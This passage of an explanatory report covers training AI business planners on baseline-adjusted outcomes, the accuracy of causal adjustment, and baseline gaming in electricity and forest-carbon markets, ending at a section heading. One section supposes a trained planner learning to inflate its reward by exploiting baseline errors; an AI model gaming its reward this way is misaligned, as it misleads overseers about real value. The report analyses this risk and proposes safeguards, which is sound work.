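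The idea goes back to counterfactual credit assignment, a 2020 method by Mesnard and colleagues that uses later events in its baseline but does not generate alternative histories. Li and colleagues also compare outcomes under shared noise. In a 100-step test with very noisy rewards, their method beat all the alternatives because the noise canceled in the comparison.

The training method in Kim and colleagues is called REINFORCE Look Back. It takes one real run and generates alternatives to it, usually three, that start from the same situation and meet the same shocks. It then scores each of the four against the average of the other three. They prove that this leaves the expected update unchanged under these conditions:

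- The model's counterfactuals are exact.
- The planner chooses the alternative actions afresh, without seeing the shocks that follow.
- The shocks are independent of one another and of the planner.

The independence condition allows shocks with lasting effects if the record of the situation includes them, such as last week's fuel price. It rules out lasting influences that nobody recorded. For example, a rival may spend the quarter quietly preparing to open stores. If local managers know this and choose a defensive plan, the model may wrongly attribute the lost sales to the plan. Kim and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

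An "exact" replay doesn't have to show what would have happened to each customer. Suppose half of new customers return under either of two plans. The same customers might return under both, or each plan might keep exactly the customers the other loses. Records of single quarters can't distinguish these two accounts, because each customer experiences only one plan. But both give the correct average effect of zero, and Kim and colleagues prove that either would leave the expected update correct. The choice affects only the noise, so a developer can train on such comparisons without knowing which account is true.

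### When sharing shocks adds noise

Whether shared shocks reduce the noise in training depends on two quantities. The first, σ_luck, is the standard deviation of the planner's average return as the shocks vary. The second, σ_inter, measures how much an action's advantage over that average depends on the shocks. Kim and colleagues prove that Look Back has less variance than the same method with independent shocks whenever

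σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) σ_inter

where m is the number of runs in a group. With four runs, luck must be about 3.8 times as large as the interaction. If shocks move the grocery region's profit by $15,000 and change the relative merits of its plans by $3,000, the ratio is 5 and shared shocks are sure to help.

The interaction matters because all the runs in a group share the same conditions. If four plans are all tried in the same hot week, the comparison will favor the one with the most salads, and adding more plans to that week won't correct this. Trying the four plans in four different weeks would at least cover different weather. Kim and colleagues found the lowest variance with groups of four to eight, because groups of that size still let a fixed number of runs cover many different shocks.

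The ratio of 3.8 guarantees an improvement, but a lower one may be enough. In a minimal example with two actions and groups of four, the break-even ratio was 1.58. Sharing shocks gave 3.45 times the variance of independent shocks when there was no common luck, and 0.35 times the variance of independent shocks when the ratio was 3.

### Results in bandits and a game

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on a one-step problem called a bandit. The agent sees a whole number from −10 to 10 and should choose the same number. Random noise shifts its choice, and the reward then falls with the square of the error. The table gives the variance of the updates for two noise levels, and the bias as a multiple of the size of the correct update.

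| Method | Variance, noise 0.1 | Variance, noise 60 | Bias, noise 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks, true simulator | 70.6 | 268,276 | None |
| Independent shocks, learned world model | 70.5 | 265,281 | 1.79 |
| Counterfactual credit assignment | 36.8 | 121,238 | 8.70 |
| Look Back, true simulator | 70.6 | 5,989 | None |
| Look Back, learned counterfactual model | 70.6 | 5,987 | 0.003 |

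With heavy noise, sharing the shocks cut the variance by a factor of about 45. The learned counterfactual model did as well as the true simulator, while the ordinary world model added substantial bias. After 10 million tries, Look Back with true counterfactuals averaged a reward of −25.5, compared with −56.9 for independent shocks and a best possible average of zero.

This problem suits the method unusually well, and Kim and colleagues could also train the counterfactual model on pairs of outcomes with the same noise, which a company never observes. They therefore tried a version of Chrome's dinosaur game, where the player must jump over, duck under or ignore obstacles. They trained an ordinary world model on 150,000 recorded decisions without any pairs. To get a counterfactual, they ran this model backwards to recover the noise behind a recorded frame, then forwards with the same noise and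 a different action.

With the learned counterfactual model, the trained player hit 3.8 percent of obstacles, close to the 3.3 percent it hit when the real game supplied the replays. With independent shocks, it hit 7.3 percent using the real game and 7.9 percent using the learned world model. Results with independent shocks varied very widely between training runs, so a few failed runs probably explain much of the gap. Look Back therefore did better than the methods most like it, but no better than PPO, the best standard training algorithm, which uses no counterfactuals and also hit 3.3 percent.

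### What a company can replay

A grocer's plan doesn't affect fuel prices or the weather, so an analyst can record them and replay them under another plan. Likewise, the obstacles in the dinosaur game arrive in the same order whether the dinosaur jumps or ducks. But customers, rivals and suppliers respond to the plan, so the analyst has to predict how they would respond to a different one.

Even recorded sales depend on how much the plan ordered. Suppose a store sells 900 salads and runs out halfway through the day. A replay that treats recorded sales as demand would count every extra salad as waste and penalize any plan that orders more. SMB Bench's instructions to the trained model suggest scaling sales up based on the hours in stock, which puts demand at 1,800. But if most shoppers come in the morning, 1,800 is too high, and the replay will favor overstocking.

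A wrong assumption about customers can reverse the ranking of plans. While preparing their final test, Bansal and colleagues changed the untrained model's instructions so that it protected all customers from the first day and kept smaller stocks. This improved the average result by $10,616 in quarters when short deliveries drove customers away, but worsened it by $9,346 in normal quarters. A company that trained a planner in the wrong version would teach it a habit that costs the company money. SMB Bench can't show which version a real wholesaler faces, because the researchers specified how customers react.

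Kim and colleagues prove that the bias in each group's update is at most

z · η

where η is the average absolute error in the model's predicted returns and z is the largest possible size of ∇ log π(a). Running more replays with the same model does not reduce η.

Suppose a grocer's simulator is built on the assumption that rivals never match a price cut, so it overrates price cuts by $3,000 a week. Its random error has a standard deviation of $3,000, compared with about $9,500 for the nine-region comparison. For a single week the simulator is more accurate, with a typical error of about $4,200 including the bias. Averaging over more independent outcomes reduces the random error of both methods, but it doesn't reduce the simulator's $3,000 bias. If the regional comparison has no bias, it is as accurate as the simulator after nine outcomes and more accurate after that.

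As with control variates, errors that affect every plan equally do no harm. The dangerous errors concern responses to a particular plan, and are likely to be largest for plans unlike anything the company has tried. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, the limit on the bias grows with the square root of how much more common a situation is in the replays than in the training data, so the limit is ten times as high for a situation that is 100 times as common.

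This suggests using replay mainly to estimate what the old plan would have earned. The actual result reflects how real customers and rivals responded to the new plan, and the company has years of data on how they behave under the old one. The analyst would feed the simulator only shocks that the new plan could not affect. This works like a control variate, except that the simulator can represent effects that a simple formula misses, such as a heatwave that raises sales only until the shelves are empty.

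Unlike the other adjustments, replay can also score the seven plans that the region never carried out, which would give a group method eight results for the same week. However, the simulator must then predict responses to new plans, and those are its least reliable predictions. Before relying on those scores, a company can replay past quarters in which it changed plans and check whether the simulator predicts the change in profit that followed. Quarters in which nothing changed provide a much weaker test, because a simulator can predict them correctly and still get every response to a new plan wrong.

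## How accurate are adjusted outcomes in practice?

A company can compare a profit forecast with the profit it later earns, but it never observes a plan's true effect. The closest substitute is a randomized experiment, which removes confounding by assigning the treatment at random. It still leaves random noise, and shows how much. Researchers also use experiments to test other methods, by estimating the effect without the randomized control group and comparing that estimate with the experiment's result. Much of this evidence comes from online advertising, where companies can randomize over millions of people.

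### Noise in large experiments

In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analyzed 25 advertising experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages spent a total of $2.8 million. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. A campaign with an estimated return of 10 percent could therefore have lost 40 percent or gained 60 percent.

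The intervals are wide because most people buy nothing from a given retailer in a two-week period, while a few spend a lot. The standard deviation of sales per person was typically about ten times the mean. An earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), describes a typical campaign. The ads cost 14 cents per person. Sales averaged $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, and half of each sale was gross profit. To earn a 25 percent return, the ads had to add 17.5 cents of gross profit per person, or 35 cents of sales.

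With n people in each of two groups, the expected t-statistic (the effect divided by its standard error) is

t = √(n/2) × Δ/σ, so n = 2(tσ/Δ)²

where Δ is the difference the experiment has to detect and σ is the standard deviation of sales. An expected t of 3 gives about a 91 percent chance of detecting the difference. To show that this campaign had any effect, Δ is $0.35, and each group needs 2 × (3 × 75/0.35)², or about 827,000 people. To show that it made money, the experiment has to distinguish 35 cents of extra sales from the 28 cents needed to break even. Δ is then only $0.07, and each group needs about 20.7 million people. A difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people.

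Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment typically needs more than 10 million person-weeks (one person observed for one week). Only ten of the 25 experiments could reliably detect any effect on sales from a campaign that broke even, and only three could reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10 percent return from zero.

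Control variates made the estimates only modestly more precise. Using past sales as a control variate reduced the variance by up to 40 percent. Even a 50 percent reduction, like the one CUPED achieved at Bing, narrows the confidence interval by only 29 percent.

### Advertising estimates without a control group

Without a randomly chosen control group, small differences between people can outweigh an effect of this size. If the people who saw the ads would have spent 10 percent more than the others anyway, that 70-cent gap would be twice the typical campaign's effect. Such gaps are likely because advertisers try to reach people who are inclined to buy.

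Gordon and colleagues tested whether detailed data can correct for this. In 2019 they compared the results of several standard methods with those of 15 experiments at Facebook. Their follow-up, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), covers 563 experiments. Some tested several versions of a campaign, so there were 663 pairs of test and control groups and 1,673 measured outcomes. In the median experiment, 77 percent of the test group saw the ad. The researchers ignored the control group and compared users in the test group who saw the ad with those who did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 user characteristics.

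One method, propensity matching, estimates each user's chance of seeing the ad and compares users with similar chances. The other, double machine learning, also predicts whether each user will buy, and uses both predictions to correct the comparison. The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage increase in an outcome among people who saw the ad.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
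|---|---|---|---|
| Page views, searches | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a cart, starting checkout | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases, sign-ups | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning and propensity matching usually came closer to the experiment than an unadjusted comparison did, but their errors were still large. For purchases and sign-ups, the median errors were 57 and 56 percentage points, respectively.

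These errors would matter less if the estimates still ranked the campaigns correctly. To check this, the next table divides the campaigns into tenths by their lift in the experiment and gives the median lift in some of those tenths.

| Tenth of campaigns | Page views, searches: experiment | Double machine learning | Purchases, sign-ups: experiment | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
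| Lowest | −0.5% | 23% | −1.4% | 12% |
| Third | 2.5% | 39% | 1.0% | 8% |
| Fifth | 19% | 86% | 3.7% | −7% |
| Seventh | 51% | 189% | 14.5% | 17% |
| Ninth | 127% | 338% | 60% | 63% |
| Highest | 235% | 281% | 147% | 168% |

For page views and searches, the adjusted estimates mostly rise with the true lift. For purchases and sign-ups, they show no clear order across the lowest seven tenths of campaigns ranked by true lift, and only the best campaigns stand out. In the fifth tenth, the middle half of individual estimates run from −62 to 41 percent. Noise in the experiments explains some of this disorder, since about 40 percent of their lifts for purchases and sign-ups were not statistically distinguishable from zero. A planner rewarded with these estimates could learn to choose outstanding campaigns over weak ones, but it would learn little about how ordinary campaigns differ.

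Gordon and colleagues blame missing data more than poor models. Facebook chooses each ad through an auction that depends on constantly changing predictions about the user. It does not keep all the data it used for each choice, so analysts can't fully adjust for those choices.

### A software feature

Adjustment did better in a test at Microsoft. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) studied a Windows feature that the company switched on for a random set of devices, while other users could switch it on themselves. Users who switched it on used their devices more, so a simple comparison was biased. Careful adjustment removed all the bias for a general measure of device performance. For the measure the feature was meant to change, the best methods estimated a fall of 54 percent, compared with 43 percent in the experiment.

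The characteristics Microsoft had recorded explained almost none of the variation in that second measure, a sign that something important was missing. When the researchers did not tune the machine-learning models to the data, the adjusted estimates could also be as biased as the simple comparison.

The bias was similar in every subgroup of users, and the adjusted estimates correctly showed that the feature had larger effects on heavily used devices. Estimates can therefore be wrong about the size of an effect and still show where it is larger, which is encouraging for training. But this result comes from a single feature. A planner has to compare different plans, and people may choose those plans for different reasons.

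### LaLonde's test

Robert LaLonde introduced this kind of test in 1986, using a job-training program for Americans with very poor employment prospects. Imbens and Xu (2024) describe the test in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* and repeat it with modern methods. According to the original experiment, the program raised annual earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the randomly assigned control group with people from two national surveys. In 1975, before the program, the men in one survey had earned an average of $14,000 and those in the other $19,000, while the trainees had earned $3,000.

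LaLonde tried seven regression methods, two of them forms of difference-in-differences. The estimates varied widely, and many showed large losses from a program that had raised earnings. A model's fit to the data gave little indication of whether its estimate was close to the experimental one.

Imbens and Xu mainly used a subset of the men for whom earlier earnings were also available. The experiment gave an effect of $1,794 for this group. Several modern methods came close to that figure when one survey served as the comparison group, but estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 with the other survey. When the researchers restricted this second comparison to people with similar characteristics, the estimates were closer together, but all were negative, while the matching experimental figure was $306. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance as the explanation.

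Even the successful comparison may have been accurate by luck. Imbens and Xu used the same methods to estimate the program's effect on earnings in 1975. The true effect was zero because the training had not yet begun, but every method estimated a large loss. The methods also did worse for individuals than on average, which is a problem for rewards because each plan is scored individually. In the full sample, the estimated effects for different trainees ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the survey comparison.

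A grocer can run the same check on past launches by estimating each plan's "effect" on profit in the month before it started. If bold plans seem to beat cautious ones before either kind has begun, the baseline is missing something related to the choice of plan. This check would not catch a boom that begins in the same week as the launch.

### Comparisons between regions

Agreement among methods is weak evidence that they are right. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers in which units started treatment at different times. Estimates from the standard regression and two newer methods had correlations of about 0.9. Switching to a newer method changed the sign of 12 to 15 percent of the estimates, but only 3 to 4 percent of all estimates changed sign by a statistically significant amount, so the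 wrong signs that Baker and colleagues warn about seem fairly uncommon in practice. But all these methods assume parallel trends, so their agreement can't show that the assumption holds.

*A Design-Based Perspective on Synthetic Control Methods* (2021) shows that synthetic control can be biased even when the region that gets the plan is chosen at random. Suppose three regions always earn 10, 20 and 60, and the plan has no effect. If the region earning 10 gets the plan, the closest weighted average of the others is 20, so the estimated effect is −10. For the region earning 20, the match is exact and the estimate is 0. For the region earning 60, the closest average is again 20, so the estimate is +40. The three estimates average +10 instead of 0.

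Comparing each region with the simple average of the other two gives errors of −30, −15 and +45, which average to zero. This method is unbiased, but its typical error is about 32, compared with 24 for synthetic control. With so few regions, a company may reasonably prefer synthetic control despite its bias. Similarly, *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) finds in simulations that when only a few large units can be treated, choosing matching treated and comparison units can work much better than choosing them at random. Neither result shows how accurate synthetic control is for real business plans.

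### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

When there is no experiment to check against, an analyst can ask how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to erase the estimated effect. This is called sensitivity analysis. A common version, which *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes, gives the size of the bias as

bias = √[R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)] × s_Y/s_D

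Here R²_D is the share of the variation in plan choice that the hidden cause explains, and s_D is the standard deviation of plan choice. Some variation in outcomes remains after the analyst accounts for the plan. R²_Y is the share of that remaining variation that the hidden cause explains, and s_Y is its standard deviation. If the analyst has already adjusted for other factors, all four quantities refer to what is left after that adjustment.

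Suppose a grocery chain has tried equal numbers of bold and cautious plans, and the bold ones averaged $4,000 a week more after adjustment. Within each kind of plan, adjusted outcomes have a standard deviation of $9,500. If bold plans are coded as 1 and cautious ones as 0, s_D is 0.5, so s_Y/s_D is $19,000. A hidden cause that explained 19 percent of the variation in plan choice and 19 percent of the remaining variation in outcomes would produce a bias of about $4,000, enough to erase the difference. This 19 percent is the robustness value. A cause that explains less than 19 percent of each cannot account for the whole difference.

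The boom in the earlier example would be strong enough. It added $10,000 to weekly profit, and 80 percent of bold plans but 30 percent of cautious ones ran during it. It would explain about 25 percent of the variation in plan choice and 20 percent of the remaining variation in outcomes, so the formula gives a bias of $5,000. Subtracting that bias would leave the bold plans worse by $1,000.

The estimated effect of the typical advertising campaign would be far more fragile if the retailer had no random control group. The same calculation gives a robustness value of about 0.23 percent, so a hidden cause that explained that share of the variation in both who saw the ads and how much people spent could account for the entire estimated effect.

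Analysts often judge a robustness value by comparing it with the strength of causes they have measured. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) uses a related measure to examine whether eating fish raises blood mercury. A hidden cause would need a strength of 0.57 to make the effect statistically insignificant. Race, the strongest measured cause, had a strength of 0.19, so the paper considers a hidden cause three times as strong implausible. This comparison is reassuring only if the analyst has measured some of the important causes. If a grocer had recorded only minor ones, almost any robustness value would look high by comparison.

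Passing this test also doesn't mean that the size of the effect is right. Young and Dillon's estimate of a 54 percent fall passed easily, because no plausible hidden cause could have reduced such a large effect to zero, but it was still too large by 11 percentage points. They recommend testing against values other than zero, such as the cost of the treatment. For the grocer, a hidden cause that explained only 10 percent of both plan choice and outcomes would halve the bold plans' advantage to $2,000. If bold plans cost an extra $2,500 a week that the profit figures leave out, that hidden cause would be enough to make cautious plans the better choice.

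### Applying the evidence to a company-wide plan

The advertising results don't show how noisy the outcome of a company-wide plan will be. Differences between individual customers matter less at that scale. If sales per customer have a standard deviation of ten times the mean, total sales to a million independent customers have a standard deviation of only 1 percent of their mean. Shared shocks such as a recession don't average out, and a company that uses one plan everywhere has no comparison group for removing their effects.

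An experiment at eBay is closer to the grocer's problem because it varied search advertising by region. Lewis and Rao put its scale easily in the tens of millions of dollars. The ads raised total sales by an estimated 0.44 percent, with a standard error of 0.62 percent. That implies a return of −68 percent, but the confidence interval reached +16 percent. The experiment therefore could not rule out that the ads were profitable, even though eBay had far more data than most companies have about any one plan.

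None of these comparisons with experiments tested a forecast from a company's own history, which is often the only baseline available for a company-wide plan. They also don't show how strong residual confounding will be when managers choose the plans. It could be weaker than at Facebook, where software targets people likely to respond, or stronger, because managers may act on local knowledge they never write down.

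Unlike Facebook's analysts, developers of an AI planner can save all the input the planner received when it proposed a plan, along with the probability that it would propose each alternative. If the company carried out every proposal, analysts would know exactly how the plans were chosen. But people usually decide which proposals go ahead, and their reasons are harder to record.

A company can also choose plans at random for some launches and check its usual adjustment against the results, but this check can miss serious errors. With 20 bold and 20 cautious launches and a standard deviation of $9,500, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about $3,000, so the company could easily miss a false advantage of $5,000.

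Larger experiments would reduce that noise, but they could not show that the adjustment works for other kinds of plan. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that experiments can reveal bias in estimates from other data but cannot in general validate those estimates. Correcting the bias requires an assumption about how smoothly it changes from one case to another. For example, if the grocer randomizes only small price changes, it must assume that its adjustment is about as accurate for large ones.

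## Can a planner profit from the way the baseline is set?

Errors in a baseline become more dangerous when someone can gain from them. An adjusted outcome rises by the same amount whether the result improves by $2,000 or the baseline falls by $2,000. Managers who are paid on adjusted outcomes can work this out. If plans score better when they happen to lower the baseline, training will lead a planner to propose more of them, even if it hasn't worked out why they score better.

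### Four ways to raise the score without a better plan

A planner can gain by making the weeks before the launch look worse. In the grocery data, profit rose from $100,000 to $112,000, and difference-in-differences gave an effect of $5,330. Suppose the region had delayed a promotion until after the launch, and $3,000 of profit had moved with it. Profit would have gone from $97,000 to $115,000, and the estimate would have been $11,330. The chain would earn nothing extra, but the reward would rise by $6,000 because the postponed profit both lowers the baseline and raises the result.

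This works only if no one's score is reduced for the bad week. If the planner were scored every week on the change from the week before, postponing the $3,000 would lower its score by $3,000 in the first week, raise it by $6,000 in the second and lower it by $3,000 in the third, for a total of zero.

A plan can also take profit from the comparison regions. Suppose its lower prices draw shoppers from region A, moving $2,000 of weekly profit from A to the region with the plan. After the launch, A earns $98,000 a week instead of $100,000. The table, in thousands of dollars, uses equal weights for difference-in-differences and the weights found earlier for synthetic control (one half each for A and B).

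| | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted outcome | 5.33 | 2.50 |
| Effect on the region with the plan, using A's profit without the diversion | 4.67 | 1.50 |
| Gain to the chain, after subtracting A's loss | 2.67 | −0.50 |

Difference-in-differences doubles the plan's true value to the chain, and synthetic control gives a positive score to a plan that loses money. In general, if a comparison region with weight w loses m because of the plan, the adjusted outcome overstates the gain to the chain by

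m(1 + w)

The score leaves out the loss m, which lowers the baseline by wm. The formula also applies if the plan harms region A without gaining anything from it, for instance by leaving A short of staff. If managers in A instead copy the new plan and earn more, the baseline rises and the plan gets too little credit.

A team can also pick a weak comparison group, or lobby for one. If several methods are defensible, it can inflate its results without falsifying data. Suppose four methods are each right on average, with independent errors whose standard deviation is $5,000. A team that always reports the most favorable of the four will overstate its plans' effects by about $5,100 on average.

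Finally, a team can profit by launching plans just after an unusually bad week. In the grocery example, regional luck has a standard deviation of $9,000 and is independent from week to week. If the chain has ten regions and launches a useless plan in whichever one just had the worst luck, difference-in-differences using a single earlier week as the baseline will show an average gain of about $15,400, because that region's luck usually returns to normal. Using the average of 52 earlier weeks instead cuts the false gain to about $300.

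### Two paper mills in Maine

Electricity markets offer unusually clear evidence of this problem, because grid operators pay large customers for using less power than a baseline. Since low use counts as a good result, a customer makes its record look worse by using more power.

ISO New England, which runs the region's grid, started such a program in 2005. It set each customer's first baseline by averaging the power the customer drew from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on five business days. After that, it updated the baseline using the customer's actual use, leaving out any day when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut back. The exclusion kept real reductions from pulling the baseline down, but it also let a customer whose offers were accepted every day keep its first baseline indefinitely.

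The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how one mill used these rules. Rumford Paper normally generated almost all of its own electricity. During the five baseline days in July 2007, it turned its generator down by 30 to 40 megawatts and bought the missing power from the grid, at an expected extra cost of $120,000. It then returned the generator to normal output and offered a "reduction" nearly every working day for six months. The program paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened, and $2.8 million of that went to Rumford.

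A smaller mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, did the same with 3 megawatts, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016). It turned its generator down shortly before 7 a.m. on each baseline day and back up just after 6 p.m. The extra power cost about $10,000, and Lincoln received $379,016. Its baseline did drift down from 19.4 to 17.7 megawatts, because Lincoln missed a few deadlines and those days entered the average.

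Over a few days in February 2008, ISO New England responded by raising the minimum price at which customers could offer reductions, from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour. At the higher price, the operator would accept fewer offers, so more ordinary days would enter the baseline. A grocer can do something similar by returning each region to the old plan for a few randomly chosen weeks a year.

Similar cases have continued elsewhere. RTO Insider's *FERC OKs $21M Settlement in Arkansas Steel Mill's DR Scheme in MISO* reports that a steel mill enrolled in another grid operator's program failed for years to reduce its electricity use.

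### Forest carbon credits

Projects that protect tropical forests sell carbon credits, each representing one metric ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the air. The number of credits depends on how much forest would have disappeared without the project. In the first generation of these projects, known as REDD+, developers forecast that loss from past clearing in a "reference area" they had chosen themselves.

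*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) checked the forecasts against synthetic controls built from unprotected forest in the same country. Of 26 project sites in six countries, only six showed some evidence of less clearing than their synthetic controls. For the 18 projects with enough public data, developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. Comparison with the synthetic controls justified 5.5 million of these, or 6.2 percent. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions.

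Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, argue that the study should be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them work for a forest-mapping company, and one sits on an advisory group of Verra, the body that certifies the credits, but their criticisms are specific. Three of the four comparison sites for one project in dense Congolese rainforest were in savanna. When they applied stricter tests of whether the synthetic controls had tracked the projects before launch, 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. Removing one filter from the method reversed the result for seven sites. They also found that the study had compared its estimates with the credits developers expected to earn instead of the smaller number issued. Correcting this and one other calculation raises the published supported share from 6.1 percent to 9.8 percent.

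These criticisms weaken the estimates for individual projects more than the overall conclusion. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. They found that 36 projects had reduced clearing, but all 44 together had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided clearing as the evaluations supported, with a 95 percent interval from 5.4 to 26.5. Without the nine largest issuers, the ratio was about 4. The synthesis includes West and colleagues' estimates, and West co-wrote it, so it is not fully independent of the earlier study.

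Hidden local threats are also an unlikely explanation. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 23 projects claimed 3.9 times as much avoided clearing as they achieved. Even a hidden cause three times as strong as travel time to the nearest town, the strongest measured cause, would leave six of the 23 projects with smaller effects than they had claimed.

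Reference areas explain part of the excess. In 17 projects with published maps, the reference areas were easier to reach than the project forests and started with less forest cover. When Swinfield and colleagues recalculated the independent estimates using the developers' reference areas for comparison, the median estimate of avoided clearing rose from 0.20 to 0.64 percent of the forest a year. They attribute much of the remaining excess to the models developers used to forecast clearing, though they stress that this breakdown is very uncertain.

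### Gaming or honest error?

Lincoln's generator cuts matched the hours when the operator was measuring, which is strong evidence of intent. FERC found that Lincoln had committed fraud, and its enforcement staff reached the same conclusion about Rumford. Both mills later settled, accepting the facts without admitting or denying fraud. But intentions were less simple than the meter data suggest, since Rumford's managers repeatedly asked the consultant who had designed the scheme whether it was legitimate and were told that it was.

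The forest evidence can't establish whether developers inflated baselines on purpose. West and colleagues give three possible reasons why the baselines were too high: developers may have expected past clearing to continue even though conditions had changed, been stuck with baselines that were usually fixed for ten years, or exaggerated to sell more credits. Swinfield and colleagues add that developers could choose among several approved methods, and that for most projects another approved method or different settings could have given a more credible figure. Both developers and certifiers earned more when projects issued more credits. Developers therefore had the motive and opportunity to inflate baselines, but honest developers whose forecasts were too high would also have sold the most credits.

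Training has the same effect as that market, because it rewards plans that reliably produce favorable errors, whether or not anyone intended them.

All this evidence comes from people and firms, and none of it shows a trained planner manipulating a baseline. A planner that can only propose plans has fewer opportunities to do so than a mill with its own generator, because people must approve and carry out what it proposes. But a planner may try many more variations during training than a manager would. The people who carry out the plans may also game the baseline, and a planner trained on their results would learn from the false gains. *Strategyproof Decision-Making in Panel Data Settings and Beyond* (Harris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) cites store managers at the clothing chain Zara who misreported their stock to head office to increase sales at their own branches.

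### Safeguards and their costs

No single safeguard blocks all four routes.

| Safeguard | Worse results before launch | Profit taken from comparison regions | Weak comparison group | Launch after a low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method fixed in advance by someone else | No | No | Yes | No |
| Regions and launch dates drawn at random and kept secret until launch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison regions beyond the plan's reach | No | Partly | No | No |
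| Reward based on the whole chain's profit | No | Yes | Partly | No |

The chain writes down the comparison regions, the earlier weeks and the formula before anyone proposes a plan. But New England's rules were also fixed and public, so the mills could work out which five days to distort. A long baseline period that ends before the planner starts work makes such distortion harder, but older weeks may be a poorer guide to the present. The chain should fix the method but keep updating the data. The ten-year forest baselines fixed the forecast, so they could not reflect later changes in the pressure on forests.

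An outside party can also set the baseline. Newer forest programs use the average rate of clearing across a whole jurisdiction, calculated by data providers who do not profit from the credits. But this method still assumes that the future will resemble the past. Swinfield and colleagues note that in jurisdictions without projects, actual clearing has differed from such predictions by as much as 100 percent. Governments could also join just before they expect clearing to fall, or allow extra clearing before they join.

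A randomized holdout keeps randomly chosen regions on the old plan. Electricity researchers use control groups in a similar way. *Residential Customer Response to Real-time Pricing* describes a 2005 experiment with 123 households in Anaheim, California, in which the treatment group used 12 percent less power than the control group during peak hours on days with special pricing. The comparison shows the group's average saving but not each household's, which is a drawback when each plan needs its own reward. Holdouts also delay good plans. If a plan adds $2,000 a week per region, keeping five regions on the old one for 12 weeks costs the chain $120,000.

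Random choice does not stop a plan from drawing shoppers out of a comparison region. *Go for the Silver*, which compares experimental and non-experimental estimates in electricity pricing programs, finds that spillovers and differences in who takes part both contribute to the errors. The chain can exclude neighboring regions from the comparison, but distant regions are usually worse matches. For example, the Congolese project's only comparison site in rainforest was more than 600 kilometers away. A plan may also affect distant regions through shared suppliers. Even if the baseline is unaffected, profit taken from a neighboring region still counts as a gain.

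Rewarding the planner for the whole chain's profit removes that false gain but makes the reward much noisier. In a ten-region chain, comparing one region with the other nine leaves a standard deviation of about $9,500. For the whole chain, regional luck alone has a standard deviation of about $28,500, even if the analyst could remove every common shock, so training would need nine times as many outcomes. A compromise is to treat the region and the one neighbor it is likely to affect as a single unit and compare them with the other eight. The standard deviation is then about $14,200, and training needs 2.25 times as many outcomes as with the one-region comparison.

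### Synthetic control when units respond to incentives

Some researchers build the incentive to manipulate into the method itself. Harris and colleagues study units that distort their early results to get a treatment they want. If no unit can change its results by more than δ, the decision-maker can allow for this by treating a unit only when

b · y − δ‖b‖ > 0

where y is the list of reported early results, b · y is the predicted benefit of treating the unit, and ‖b‖ is the length of b, the list of weights in that prediction.

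Suppose the grocery plan helps only regions that earn less than $100,000 a week, every manager wants it, and a manager can lower profit by at most $3,000. The chain should then set the cutoff at $97,000. A region that really earns $101,000 can't get below the cutoff. One that earns $99,000 can, but it has to give up more than $2,000 of profit to receive a plan it should have had anyway.

Under Harris and colleagues' assumptions, which include knowing δ, such a rule always exists when there are two options but may not when there are three or more. In tests on 18 months of real store sales with simulated manipulation, their rule did better than one that ignored manipulation, even when its estimate of δ was wrong. However, the rule decides who gets a plan and does not score the result. Subtracting $3,000 from every score would not help a developer, because training depends on differences between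 scores.

*Incentive-Aware Synthetic Control* (Ngo, Harris and colleagues, 2023) considers units that choose their own treatment. If heavy viewers of a streaming service all choose the subscription and light viewers all pay per program, no mixture of light viewers can show what a heavy viewer would have done without the subscription. The same problem would arise at the grocery chain if every fast-growing region adopted the new plan.

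Their solution is a recommendation system whose method is fixed and public before the first unit arrives. It recommends to most units the option that looks best for them, but it recommends to a few, chosen at random, the option for which it lacks data. Units don't know which kind of recommendation they have received, and the random ones are rare enough that following the advice is still worthwhile on average. Over time, enough varied units try each option to allow valid comparisons. Some units lose out by trying an option that turns out worse for them. The guarantee of valid comparisons assumes that units understand the system and weigh its advice rationally, which regional managers may not do. Ngo and colleagues also provide two statistical tests of whether the comparison units can represent a treated one. A company can run these tests on its existing data without changing who gets which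 plan.

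## What happened when adjusted business outcomes were used to train models?

Companies and researchers have trained models on adjusted outcomes mainly in advertising and trading, where results arrive quickly and in large numbers. Meta and Alibaba trained models to write advertising text by comparing texts that promoted the same thing, and both companies' ads got more clicks. Researchers who subtracted the market's return from the rewards of trading models have shown less benefit.

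### Ads that differ only in wording

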